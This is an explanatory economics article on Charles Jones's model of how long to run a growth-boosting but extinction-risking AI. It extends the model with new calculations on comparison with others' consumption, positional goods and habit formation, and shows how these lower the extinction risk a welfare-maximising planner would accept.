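# Relative consumption and positional goods as limits on the welfare gains from AI growth

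## The trade between AI growth and extinction risk, and why comparison with others matters

Relative consumption is a person's consumption compared with that of the people they measure themselves against. If people care about it as well as how much they consume, a rise in everyone's income does each person less good than the same rise would if only that person got it. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI might multiply incomes many times over and might also kill everyone. How much risk of extinction the growth would justify depends on how much good the extra income would do.

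Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects tasks that still need people to delay the large gains. At 2% a year income doubles in about 35 years, and at 10% in seven. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Faster growth and existential risk probably go together, since an AI too weak to threaten anyone would be unlikely to multiply incomes.

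### Utility, curvature and the value of a year of life

To weigh growth against extinction, economists imagine a planner who counts everyone's welfare and picks the option with the highest total, averaged over the possible outcomes. The planner compares income and survival on a single scale, utility, which assigns a number to a year of life at a given level of consumption and zero to death.

Each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility than the one before. The first thousand dollars keep a person fed, while a much later thousand might buy a third iPhone, to use Jones's example. Curvature, written γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Suppose that today's average consumption is 1 and that a year of life at that level has a utility of 6. With γ = 1, utility is 6 + log c, where c is consumption. Every doubling of consumption adds 0.69, so utility is 6.69 at twice today's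 level and 7.39 at four times, and it has no upper limit. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6.5 at twice today's consumption, 6.75 at four times and 6.98 at fifty times, and never reaches 7. A planner with γ = 2 therefore values a year of life with unlimited wealth only a sixth more than a year at today's average consumption.

For γ above 1, the general formula for utility is u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, and economists choose it to fit what people and governments pay for safety. US agencies value the life of an average American at around $10 million. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might still expect, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. This ratio, v, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It equals u(c)/(u′(c)c), the utility of a year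 of life divided by the product of consumption and its marginal utility (what one more unit adds). It rises as people get richer, because their years get better while each extra dollar does less for them.

The estimate of 6 for v is rough. Jones's 2025 paper uses consumption per person of $56,000, and the same arithmetic then gives a v of about 4.5.

### Jones's simple model

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models the trade between AI growth and extinction risk simply enough to solve by hand. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of ending humanity. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that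 all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

Suppose that running the AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption by g = 10% in every future year if all goes well. It also carries a δ = 1% chance of extinction, which would wipe out all those years. If each year of life is worth v = 6 times a year's consumption, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption for every future year. This is less than the 10% gain, so the planner runs the AI. But v rises as people get richer, and the expected loss rises with it. When v reaches 10, the loss equals the gain and the planner stops. In general, the planner runs the AI until v = g/δ. The discount rate, which measures how much less a distant year counts than a near one, drops out because the gain and the loss both extend over the whole future.

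Everything then turns on how much richer people must get before v rises from 6 to 10, and here curvature makes an enormous difference. With g = 10%, δ = 1% and a starting v of 6, Jones gets these results:

| Curvature γ | Final consumption (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With more sharply curved utility (γ = 2), the planner stops using the AI after consumption has risen 57%, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual extinction risk δ is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ.

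Jones calls his two values of δ "completely made up", and the length of time a planner would run the AI changes sharply between them. At an annual risk of δ = 1.5%, his formula implies that a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for less than seven years and accept a total risk of about 10%. The starting value of life, v, matters as much. If v were 4.5 instead of 6, the same planner would use the AI for about five years even at δ = 2%.

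The one-in-three gamble is also worth less than it seems. Utility at 55 times today's consumption is 10, and 10 times a 67% chance of survival is 6.7, compared with 6 for leaving the AI off. Jones does not print this comparison, but it follows from his formulas. It means that the planner would value a riskless doubling of everyone's consumption about as much as the whole gamble. If the utility gain from the 55-fold rise were a quarter smaller, the gamble would be almost no better than leaving the AI off.

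In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones said there was no way he would take a one-in-three chance of extinction, and concluded that his own utility function must be more sharply curved than the logarithm. The value of life rises with consumption, so people in poor countries stand to gain more from growth and have reason to accept more risk than people in rich ones. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article about the model, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does.

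In a second model in the same paper, the gains from AI arrive over time instead of instantly. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and there is a single chance of extinction when AI is adopted. The planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 35% when γ is just above 1, 4.9% when γ = 2 and 1.9% when γ = 3. Even if AI made consumption infinite on the first day, the last two figures would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because the utility of consumption has a ceiling. If AI also halved the death rate, the planner would accept far more risk, up to 29% with γ = 2 and 26.5% with γ = 3, because years of life gained and lost are in the same units and the ceiling does not apply to them. Comparison with others, which may reduce the value of consumption, does not obviously reduce the value of curing cancer.

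Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI in the simple model too. In that model, Jones assumed that consumption stays constant once the AI is turned off. Tom Houlden's post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which summarises and extends Jones's paper, lets consumption grow at 2% a year instead. In the case that changed most, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer used it at all. For most of Houlden's other parameter values, the change was modest.

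### What a raise is worth when everyone gets one

In both of Jones's models, a person's wellbeing depends only on their own consumption. Economists routinely make this assumption, and for many purposes it does no harm. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises a broader objection, that a goal stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good. Comparison with others is a narrower omission, and economists can try to measure it.

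AI growth would raise everybody's consumption together. Jones calculates the gain to society by multiplying the value of extra consumption to one person by the number of people. That is correct if each person would value the increase just as much whether or not others shared it. But if people judge their consumption against a reference level C, set by what others consume, part of the pleasure of consuming more comes from moving up relative to C. That part disappears when C rises by the same percentage. The comparison weight, ζ, is the share of the private gain that disappears. If ζ is 0.3, a 10% increase for everyone does each person about as much good as a 7% increase would do that person alone. Jones's assumption holds when ζ = 0, while general growth in consumption does nobody any good if ζ = 1. Growth models that include comparison put C inside the utility function, usually as the ratio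 c/C, where c is a person's own consumption.

The idea is much older than those models. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen described conspicuous consumption and conspicuous leisure, which mean spending money and wasting time where others can see it, as proof of rank. An earlier example is medieval San Gimignano, in Tuscany, where the leading families built some eighty uninhabited towers to show the town their power and wealth. A tower did this only while it was taller than someone else's, so if every family had added ten metres, they would have used a great deal of stone without changing their ranking.

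James Duesenberry turned the idea into the relative income hypothesis in *Income, Saving and the Theory of Consumer Behaviour* (1949). The hypothesis has two parts. First, the share of income a household spends depends on its position in the income distribution, not on its absolute income. If every income doubled, each household would keep its position and spend the same share as before. Second, households get used to the highest standard of living they have reached and find it hard to spend less.

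Fred Hirsch, an Austrian-born British economist, introduced the term positional good in *Social Limits to Growth* (1977). He used it for goods whose value to their owner depends on how they compare with what others have, and for goods whose supply cannot grow with income. Status and power are of the first kind, since they consist in being ahead of others. The second kind includes land for suburban houses and goods that get worse as more people use them. Hirsch concluded that growth could not deliver the middle-class life for everyone that people had long expected of it. For example, someone who is the first in the family to get a university degree has done better than their grandparents, but if most rivals for a job also have degrees, that person may be less likely to get it than a grandfather who had only finished school. Later economists, including Robert Frank, have used the term only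 for the first kind of good.

Discussions of relative consumption often conflate three effects: comparison with others, adaptation to one's own past consumption, and competition for goods in fixed supply. Duesenberry's second claim is about adaptation and Hirsch's point about suburban land is about supply, so neither depends on comparison with others. Suppose a household's income doubles. If it compares itself with its neighbours, it benefits less when their incomes double too, and the loss is immediate. If it gets used to what it has, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation, the benefit fades over the following years even if nobody else's income rises. If it wants a house on one particular beach and everyone's income doubles, it has to bid against people who are also twice as rich. The price of the houses doubles and the same families end up in them, even if none of them envies the others.

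These differences between hedonic adaptation and comparison affect what AI growth would be worth. Adaptation reduces the benefit of a raise whether one person gets it or everyone does, so it does not by itself make a raise worth more to someone when others don't get one. It also takes time, so people whose consumption grows fast enough can stay ahead of what they are used to for as long as the growth lasts. Faster growth does not help with comparison, because the reference level rises exactly as fast as consumption does. Either could explain the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people and countries are happier at any one time but faster long-run growth does not bring faster-rising happiness, so the paradox alone is not enough to tell which is at work.

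Fixed supply acts through prices, so its effect could be counted twice. Statisticians deduct price rises when they calculate the growth of real consumption, so if the beach takes a rising share of everyone's spending, some of the loss should already appear as a lower g. Those statistics don't measure the disappointment of having no more than one's neighbours. Fixed supply also limits only some goods, so a household that AI growth brings no nearer to the beach could still have more food, better medicine and a warmer house.

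## Growth models in which people compare their consumption with others'

The formula that most growth models use for comparison with others comes from research on the stock market. American shares have historically earned much more than safe assets, and economists struggled to explain the size of this gap, called the equity premium, if people care only about how much they consume. In 1990 Andrew Abel proposed a utility function in which people judge their consumption against a reference level. His paper *Asset Prices under Habit Formation and Catching up with the Joneses* showed that, for some parameter values, people with these preferences would demand a premium as large as the historical one.

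Abel's reference level can include both other people's consumption in the previous period and the person's own. Campbell, in *Notes on Exotic Utility Functions*, represents the mix with a single parameter, D. At D = 0 people compare their consumption only with others', and at D = 1 only with their own past consumption. Galí (1994), in *Keeping Up with the Joneses*, studied how comparison with others affects the choice between shares and safe assets. In his model, people compare their consumption with what others consume now rather than in the previous period, and growth models with comparison mostly use this timing too.

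Turri (2026), in *Human, All Too Human Growth*, sets out the standard form in the notation used here. A person values a blend of absolute consumption c and relative consumption c/C, in which the comparison weight ζ is the exponent on the relative part:

c^(1−ζ) × (c/C)^ζ = c / C^ζ

The right-hand side, c/C^ζ, is the person's own consumption divided by the reference level raised to the power ζ, and it replaces c in the usual utility function. With logarithmic utility, u = ū + ln c − ζ ln C. For other curvatures, u = ū + (c/C^ζ)^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

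Suppose utility is logarithmic, ζ = 0.2, and everybody starts with the same consumption. If one person's consumption doubles and nobody else's does, that person gains ln 2, or 0.69. If everybody's doubles, the reference level doubles too, which takes away 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14, so each person gains only 0.55. If everybody's doubles except one person's, that person loses 0.14, though they can still buy everything they could before. This is the same loss as from a 13% cut in their own consumption with everyone else's unchanged.

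The same split holds for small raises. *Growth and Keeping up with the Joneses* (Wendner, 2009) defines the weight as the fraction of the marginal utility of consumption that comes from a rise in c/C.

One household's spending barely changes average consumption, C, so each household reasonably treats C as given and ignores the harm its spending does to others. Carroll, Overland and Weil built comparison into a growth model in the late 1990s, in *Comparison Utility in a Growth Model*. They found that, because people ignore this effect, higher growth gives them less utility than it gives people who compare themselves only with their own past. A planner would take the effect into account, and Abel (2003), in *Optimal Taxation When Consumers Have Endogenous Benchmark Levels of Consumption*, asks which taxes would lead a market economy to the planner's choice.

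### Comparison in Jones's stopping rule

No published model appears to have added comparison with others to Jones's model of how long to run a dangerous AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also weighs AI growth against extinction, and in some of its calculations the chance of extinction at any moment rises with the logarithm of consumption. Acemoglu and Lensman, whose work *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* surveys, show that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. Neither seems to include a reference level. The calculations below put the standard comparison formula into Jones's model and change nothing else.

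Let today's average consumption C be 1 and the utility of a person who consumes c be u = 6 + ln c − ζ ln C, so that a year of life at today's average consumption has a utility of 6 for any ζ. The observed value of a year of life, v = 6, comes from choices in which people trade their own consumption against their own safety. A worker who accepts higher pay for a more dangerous job raises c but leaves C unchanged. For that worker, a 1% raise adds 0.01 to utility, so a year of life is worth 6 / 1 = 6 years of consumption. The new formula therefore fits the same evidence on safety as Jones's did.

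AI growth moves c and C together. Along that path utility is 6 + (1−ζ) ln c. One more year of running the AI raises everyone's utility by (1−ζ)g, and it carries a probability δ of losing all of it. The planner stops when the two are equal:

δ × [6 + (1−ζ) ln c*] = (1−ζ)g

which gives

ln c* = g/δ − 6/(1−ζ)

At ζ = 0 this is Jones's rule. Comparison with others makes a year of life worth more relative to consumption. An individual would give up six years' consumption for an extra year of life, but to the planner that year is worth 6/(1−ζ) years of consumption for everybody, or 7.5 at ζ = 0.2, because consumption does each person less good when everyone else has it too. This assumes that comparison lowers the value of extra consumption but not the value of being alive.

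The curvature γ = 2 takes one more line of algebra. Utility along the shared path is 7 − 1/c^(1−ζ), and the planner stops when c^(1−ζ) reaches [1 + (1−ζ)g/δ]/7. With Jones's g = 10% and δ = 1%, the two rules give these results:

| Comparison weight ζ | γ = 1: final consumption | Years of AI | Extinction risk | γ = 2: final consumption | Years of AI | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
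| 0 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 28.0 | 33 | 28% | 1.49 | 4.0 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 12.2 | 25 | 22% | 1.37 | 3.1 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 14 | 13% | 1.21 | 1.9 | 2% |
| 0.4 or more | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

With logarithmic utility, a weight of 0.2 cuts the planned rise in consumption from 55-fold to 12-fold. The effect is so large because the value of life rises slowly under logarithmic utility, by one unit for every ten years of 10% growth. It must rise four units to get from 6 to Jones's stopping point of 10, but only two and a half units when the weight raises its starting value to 7.5.

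The shorter gamble is also worth less. At ζ = 0.2, utility after the 12-fold rise is 8, and a 78% chance of survival reduces its expected value to 6.2, compared with 6 for leaving the AI off. The planner would value the gamble as much as a riskless rise of about one third in everyone's consumption. Without comparison, Jones's original plan, 40 years of AI at a one-in-three risk, was worth a riskless doubling. That plan is worse than no AI if ζ exceeds about 0.26.

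At ζ = 0.4 the planner never switches the AI on, and this threshold is the same for both curvatures because the decision to start depends only on the first year. A 10% raise for everyone is worth (1−ζ) × 10% of a year's consumption, and a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6%. The gain and the loss are equal when 1−ζ = 0.6. The constant ū is set so that v = 6 at the start for every γ. Curvature affects only how fast the value of life rises as people get richer, so it makes no difference until after the first year.

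The general threshold is ζ = 1 − vδ/g, so the value of 0.4 depends on Jones's choice of numbers. If the annual extinction risk δ is 1.5% instead of 1%, the threshold falls to 0.1, and a mild concern with others' consumption is enough to keep the AI off. If δ is 0.5%, the threshold rises to 0.7. With δ at 1% and the lower value of life implied by Jones's 2025 figures, v = 4.5, it is 0.55. Because δ is made up and the threshold is so sensitive to it, the threshold can't be used to decide whether to build the AI. The formula does show that comparison matters most when the AI's benefits only narrowly exceed its risks.

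### Why comparison can leave growth alone and still change the choice about extinction

There is a result in growth theory which seems to imply that none of this should matter. Turri, an economist at the London School of Economics, calls it a folk theorem, because it was implicit in earlier papers. Under the standard form, comparison with others does not make a market economy grow too fast or too slowly. The economy grows exactly as it would if nobody compared themselves with anyone and utility had the curvature

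γ̃ = ζ + (1−ζ)γ

How much people save depends on the marginal utility of consumption next year relative to this year. An individual takes others' consumption as given, and as everyone's consumption grows, the marginal utility the individual perceives falls in proportion to c^(−γ̃). The planner's marginal utility is only 1−ζ times as large in every year, because the planner knows that C will rise as well. This factor cancels when the planner compares next year with this year, so the planner's growth rate is the same as the market's.

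If γ = 2 and ζ = 0.2, then γ̃ = 1.8. In the simplest model of endogenous growth, in which output is proportional to capital, consumption grows at the rate of return minus the discount rate, divided by the curvature. If capital returns 5% and people discount the future at 1%, growth is 2% a year without comparison and 2.2% with it. With logarithmic utility, γ̃ = 1 for every ζ, so comparison does not affect growth.

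Choices about extinction are different because the planner weighs a little more consumption against the whole utility of being alive. The factor 1−ζ multiplies the consumption but not the utility of being alive, so it does not cancel. Two economies could therefore save the same amounts and grow at the same rate for a century while their planners disagreed completely about a 22% risk of extinction. If the standard form is right, ζ also cannot be estimated from data on saving and growth. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as what people report about their lives or what they choose in surveys.

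A change in γ̃ can also produce misleading results. In *Relative Consumption, Relative Wealth, and Long-Run Growth*, Hof and Prettner (2019) warned that raising ζ in the standard form strengthens comparison but also necessarily lowers the weight on absolute consumption, which changes people's willingness to postpone consumption. Economists who raise ζ to see how growth responds may then attribute to comparison an effect that comes from curvature. Once Hof and Prettner separate the two, the planner's best growth rate does not depend on comparison.

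Their warning applies to Jones's second model, the one with a single chance of extinction. Adding the standard form to that model with γ = 2 raises the acceptable risk slightly, from 4.9% at ζ = 0 to 5.2% at ζ = 0.2. The acceptable risk rises, even though people get less out of shared growth, because the curvature falls from 2 to 1.8. With flatter utility, ordinary growth of 2% a year moves people towards the ceiling more slowly, which leaves more for the AI to add.

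Wendner uses a form that avoids the problem. In it a person values c × (c/C)^(ζ/(1−ζ)), which equals c whenever everyone consumes the same amount, so the planner's curvature stays at γ whatever the comparison weight. Here are the highest acceptable risks in Jones's second model under both forms, again holding the private value of a year of life at 6:

| Comparison weight ζ | Log utility, either form | γ = 2, standard form | γ = 2, Wendner's form |
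|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

Wendner's form seems the better guide here, since it changes one thing at a time. In the simple model it gives the same threshold as the standard form, 0.4, because it defines the weight in the same way and the first year's calculation is unchanged. After the first year the two forms differ a little. At γ = 2 and ζ = 0.2, the planner stops after 2.6 years and a 29% rise in consumption under Wendner's form, compared with 3.1 years and 37% under the standard form.

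In Jones's second model, the planner accepts a single risk in return for permanently fast growth, and the largest acceptable risk falls gradually as ζ rises. In the simple model, each year of growth carries the same risk, so once the first year isn't worth its risk, no later year is either, and the planner suddenly refuses the AI. With logarithmic utility, a weight of 0.4 reduces the acceptable risk in the second model by about a quarter, a much smaller change than the simple model's drop from 33% to zero. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk stays between 3% and 6% whatever the weight and whichever form is used, so curvature matters far more than comparison.

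Comparing consumption with others' might also change how fast an economy grows, but published models differ on the effect. Wendner lists models in which it has no long-run effect and models in which it raises growth. In his own model, the effect depends on how a household's total wealth changes with age. If wealth rises, a stronger concern with others' consumption makes people spend more now and slows growth. If wealth falls because people retire early, the same concern speeds up growth.

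Comparison might make people richer, and so happier, by driving them to save. Strulik's *How Status Concerns Can Make Us Rich and Happy* (2013) models a society of two kinds of people, competitive ones who compare their wealth with the average and self-sufficient ones who do not. The competitive save more in the hope of getting ahead. They can't all succeed, and they lose some pleasure by trying, but their savings build up capital, which raises everybody's wages. In the long run both kinds of people are better off when more of the population is competitive. If generations last 25 years and people discount the future at 2% a year, the competitive gain even over a single generation, as long as comparison accounts for less than about 72% of what they value.

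The argument depends on an economy in which more saving raises growth permanently. It also has little bearing on AI, because in Jones's model AI causes the faster growth whether or not people save to outdo their neighbours. The planner needs to know how much a given rise in everyone's income would benefit people, and in Strulik's model too, a competitive person gains more from a raise of their own than from one that everyone shares.

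### If comparison matters more as people get richer

All of these forms assume, perhaps wrongly, that the comparison weight ζ stays the same however rich people become, so that someone on a dollar a day is as concerned with the neighbours, in proportion, as a millionaire. Turri gives two reasons to doubt this. People may turn to status only once they have met their basic needs, as Veblen and the psychologist Abraham Maslow suggested. Or, following Hirsch and Frank, the supply of high rank cannot grow, so rank becomes relatively scarce as everything else becomes plentiful.

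Turri builds the idea about scarcity into the formula by changing how absolute and relative consumption combine. The elasticity of substitution between them, η, measures how well more of one makes up for a lack of the other. The standard form has η = 1. Turri's alternative has η below 1, which makes the two complements, so more absolute consumption makes up poorly for a lack of relative consumption. Relative consumption cannot rise for everyone at once, because c/C is 1 whenever everyone consumes the same amount. As absolute consumption grows without limit, further increases therefore add less and less, and the blend that people value approaches a ceiling of ζ^(η/(η−1)), set by the fixed relative part.

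The formula becomes simple at η = 0.5. The blend is then

c / (1 − ζ + ζC)

Today's average consumption is 1, so the denominator is a weighted average of today's standard of living and everyone else's at the time. When all incomes grow together, the ratio rises toward 1/ζ but never reaches it. At ζ = 0.2 the limit is 5, so unlimited wealth for everybody would do each person as much good as a fivefold increase in consumption would do one person today if nobody else's consumption rose. At ζ = 0.5 the limit is 2, equivalent to doubling one person's consumption alone.

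The comparison weight rises as consumption grows. If it starts at 0.2, it reaches 0.33 when consumption has doubled, 0.5 at four times today's level and 0.93 at 55 times.

Applying this to extinction risk is also a new calculation, which assumes logarithmic utility and a value of life of 6. Suppose that AI offered infinite consumption at once, and that without it consumption would stay at today's level. At ζ = 0.5, utility could rise from 6 to at most 6 + ln 2 = 6.69, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 1 − 6/6.69, or about 10%. At ζ = 0.2, the maximum utility is 6 + ln 5 = 7.61, and the planner would accept a risk of at most about 21%. If consumption also grew without AI, both limits would be lower, because ordinary growth would provide part of the possible gain in utility.

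With the standard form and logarithmic utility, there is no such limit. Utility is 6 + (1−ζ) ln c, which rises without limit as consumption grows for any ζ below 1, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones found the same result in a model without comparison and thought it unappealing, which he saw as consistent with economists' habit of assuming that γ is above 1. Turri's alternative gives another reason for a ceiling, because growth for everybody would eventually stop doing people much good even if they had logarithmic utility and valued their own gains without limit.

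With the same formula in Jones's stopping rule, and with g = 10%, δ = 1% and ζ = 0.2, the planner runs the AI for about seven and a half years, until consumption has a little more than doubled, and accepts a 7% risk. Under the standard form, the planner runs it for 25 years and accepts a 22% risk. The threshold for using the AI at all stays at 0.4, because the two forms are the same at today's level of consumption.

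Turri's alternative makes less difference if curvature already puts a ceiling on utility. With γ = 2 and no comparison, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 14% when the alternative is today's consumption forever. With η = 0.5, the ceiling is 7 − ζ, so the highest justified risk falls to 12% at ζ = 0.2 and 8% at ζ = 0.5. Someone who believes that γ is 2 or more would therefore reject a large risk of extinction for the sake of consumption even if people did not compare their consumption with others'.

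The ceiling depends heavily on η, which Turri does not estimate. With logarithmic utility and ζ = 0.2, the highest risk that infinite consumption could justify is 8% at η = 0.25, 21% at η = 0.5 and 52% at η = 0.8. The results reverse when η is above 1. Absolute consumption can then easily make up for relative consumption, comparison matters less as people get richer, and very rapid growth keeps more of its value than the standard form implies.

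The case for an η below 1 rests on intuition so far. Turri cites a tradition in psychology and Veblen, Maslow, Hirsch and Frank, but does not measure whether concern with others' consumption rises with income. The idea can be tested. Suppose that η is 0.5, that ζ is 0.2 at the American level of consumption, and that people compare themselves with their compatriots. In a country with a quarter of American consumption, only about 6% of the private gain from a raise should disappear when everyone gets one.

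## Growth models in which people get used to what they have

People may also judge their consumption against what they consumed in the past. Economists model this by setting the reference level C in c/C^ζ to a person's own past consumption. They call this preference habit formation and C the habit. The weight ζ is now the share of a raise's benefit that eventually fades. At ζ = 1, people get completely used to any level of consumption.

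Constantinides (1990), in *Habit Formation*, used the idea to explain the equity premium, the puzzle that led Abel to his formula. People in his model value the difference c − ζC instead of the ratio. Carroll (2000), in *"Risky Habits" and the Marginal Propensity to Consume Out of Permanent Income*, objects that this difference can turn negative when a household's consumption drops, which leaves utility undefined, a problem the ratio avoids.

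The two forms also imply different lasting gains from wealth. Once the habit has caught up, doubling consumption also doubles c − ζC, so with logarithmic utility the difference form adds 0.69 to utility however strong the habit is. The ratio form adds only (1−ζ) × 0.69. Economists have used both forms to explain the equity premium, so the premium is poor evidence on whether people get used to being rich.

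Growth models mostly use the ratio of consumption to the level people are used to. Overland, Carroll and Weil (2000), in *Saving and Growth with Habit Formation*, wanted to explain why countries that start growing fast go on to save more. Standard theory predicts the opposite, since people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. But if people are used to a modest life, their spending lags behind their income and saving rises. Carroll simulated an economy loosely based on post-war Japan, with 30 years of growth at 2%, 30 at 6% and 30 more at 2%. When consumers did not notice the changes in growth, the saving rate rose steeply during the fast decades if they formed habits and hardly moved otherwise.

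Carroll set the weight on the habit at 0.8, an estimate from quarterly American data. But Dynan (2000), in *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, looked for habits in American households' yearly spending on food and found none.

### Staying ahead of the habit

In these models the habit moves towards current consumption at a speed θ. Carroll sets θ at 0.2, so the habit closes a fifth of the gap each year. If someone's consumption jumps by 10% and stays there, it is about 8% above their habit after one year and about 5% above it after three.

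Someone whose consumption keeps growing never lets the habit catch up. The habit changes by θ(c − C) a year, so its growth rate is θ(c/C − 1). When growth is steady, the habit grows at the same rate g as consumption, and setting the two equal gives

c/C = 1 + g/θ

With θ = 0.2, growth of 2% a year keeps consumption 10% above the habit, and growth of 10% keeps it 50% above. Suppose the habit is 100 and consumption is 150. The gap is 50, so the habit rises by 0.2 × 50 = 10 over the year, to 110. Consumption growing at 10% reaches 165, again 50% above the habit.

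Putting this ratio into the utility formula gives

c/C^ζ = c^(1−ζ) × (1 + g/θ)^ζ

People therefore benefit from both the level of consumption and its growth rate, and ζ determines how much each matters. Faster growth benefits people for as long as it lasts, while the benefit of having reached a higher level shrinks as ζ rises, reaching zero at ζ = 1.

### What ten per cent growth is worth to people who adapt

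Published models do not seem to have weighed habit formation against extinction risk, so the figures from here on are new calculations that only illustrate the mechanism. They assume the extreme case of full adaptation (ζ = 1), logarithmic utility, and a value of 6 units for a year of life in an economy growing at 2%. Raising growth to 10% lifts c/C from 1.1 to 1.5, which adds ln(1.5/1.1) = 0.31 units to every year. A planner would accept an extinction risk p only if (1 − p) × 6.31 is at least 6, so p can be at most about 5%. Without adaptation, the same acceleration justified a risk of 36% in Jones's model with a single chance of extinction.

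The 5% figure is slightly too high, because the ratio takes time to rise. It is 1.39 five years into the boom and 1.47 after ten. If people discount the future at 2% a year, this delay lowers the acceptable risk to 4.6%. The speed of adaptation matters more. If the habit closes a tenth of the gap each year, the acceptable risk is about 8%, and if it closes half, about 2%. Curvature hardly matters here, though it largely determined the results in Jones's models. With γ = 2 instead of logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk is 4.3%, because c/C rises by only 36% however rich people become.

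Carroll points out that people with habits prefer a given rise in consumption to come gradually. Suppose that people adapt fully, and that consumption is constant, rises 55-fold and is then constant again. If the rise comes overnight, the extra utility in all later years adds up to about 8 units, or 1.3 years of life. If it takes 40 years at 10% a year, the total is about 17 units. An AI that made everyone rich in a week would therefore benefit these people less than one that took a generation.

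They would also lose most of the gain when growth slowed. If growth returned to 2% after 40 years at 10%, the ratio c/C would fall from 1.5 to 1.21 within five years and to 1.13 within ten, on its way back to 1.1. People would then be more than 55 times richer than at the start but no better off. If growth stopped altogether, the ratio would fall to 1 and utility to 5.9, a little below its level before the boom. A planner who discounted the future at 2% a year and expected 40 years of fast growth followed by a return to 2% growth would accept an extinction risk of at most 2.6%.

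All of this requires complete adaptation. At ζ = 0.8, a fifth of the benefit of a higher consumption level never fades. A 55-fold rise is worth 4 units to someone who does not adapt, so 0.8 units of the gain are permanent. The faster growth adds 0.8 × 0.31 = 0.25 units, and only while it continues.

### Whether people foresee their own adaptation

The figure of 6 units for a year of life comes from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. It is right only if those workers do not foresee that they will get used to higher pay, and so expect a 1% raise to add 0.01 to utility every year for life.

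A worker who foresees full adaptation knows that the pleasure of a raise will soon be gone. With θ = 0.2, growth of 2% and a discount rate of 2%, a 1% raise is worth on average only about 0.0008 units a year to this worker. If the worker also asks for just six years' consumption in return for a year of life, that year must be worth about 0.5 units to them. The gain from 10% growth is large compared with 0.5 units, and a planner who used this worker's valuation would accept a 37% risk of extinction. Jones's model gives almost exactly the same figure without any adaptation, because adaptation shrinks the benefit of the worker's raise and the benefit of AI growth in about the same proportion.

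Observed values of life therefore need no correction for adaptation that people foresee. The effect of comparison with others does not cancel out in this way, because a worker's raise does not change what the neighbours consume.

The table applies this to Jones's model with a single chance of extinction, logarithmic utility, θ = 0.2 and a discount rate of 2%. It gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

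| Weight ζ | Reference level is others' current consumption | Own past consumption, adaptation unforeseen | Own past consumption, adaptation foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 25% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 14% | 36% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 37% |

Adaptation that people don't foresee reduces the acceptable risk nearly as much as comparison with others does. People who don't see that today's spending will raise tomorrow's standard treat that standard as given, just as they treat their neighbours' spending as given. The remaining difference is that the standard rises with a lag, so people stay ahead of it while growth lasts. The same lag appears if people compare themselves with what others consumed a few years ago, as in Abel's model and in *Consumption Externalities, Production Externalities and Efficient Capital Accumulation under Time Non-separable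 Preferences* (Turnovsky and Monteiro, 2005). The unforeseen column therefore applies to them too.

The reasons for ignoring the effect are different, though. According to Turri, a person who fails to anticipate their own adaptation is making a mistake, while a person who takes others' consumption as given is behaving rationally, and the problem is a failure to coordinate. The lecture notes in Econ-ARK's *Consumption Models with Habit Formation* show that someone who understands habits spends less today and saves more, because today's spending makes tomorrow's less satisfying. No one can solve the problem of comparison with others by acting alone. Turnovsky and Monteiro find that it leads people who choose their own working hours to work, produce and consume too much, and they calculate the consumption tax that would correct it.

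Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, review evidence on how well people foresee adaptation, and find that people usually expect their tastes to change in the right direction but by too little. For example, healthy people expected life on chronic dialysis to rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while patients on dialysis rated it 0.56. The gap widened when researchers made the scale more precise, which suggests that it didn't arise because the two groups read the scale differently.

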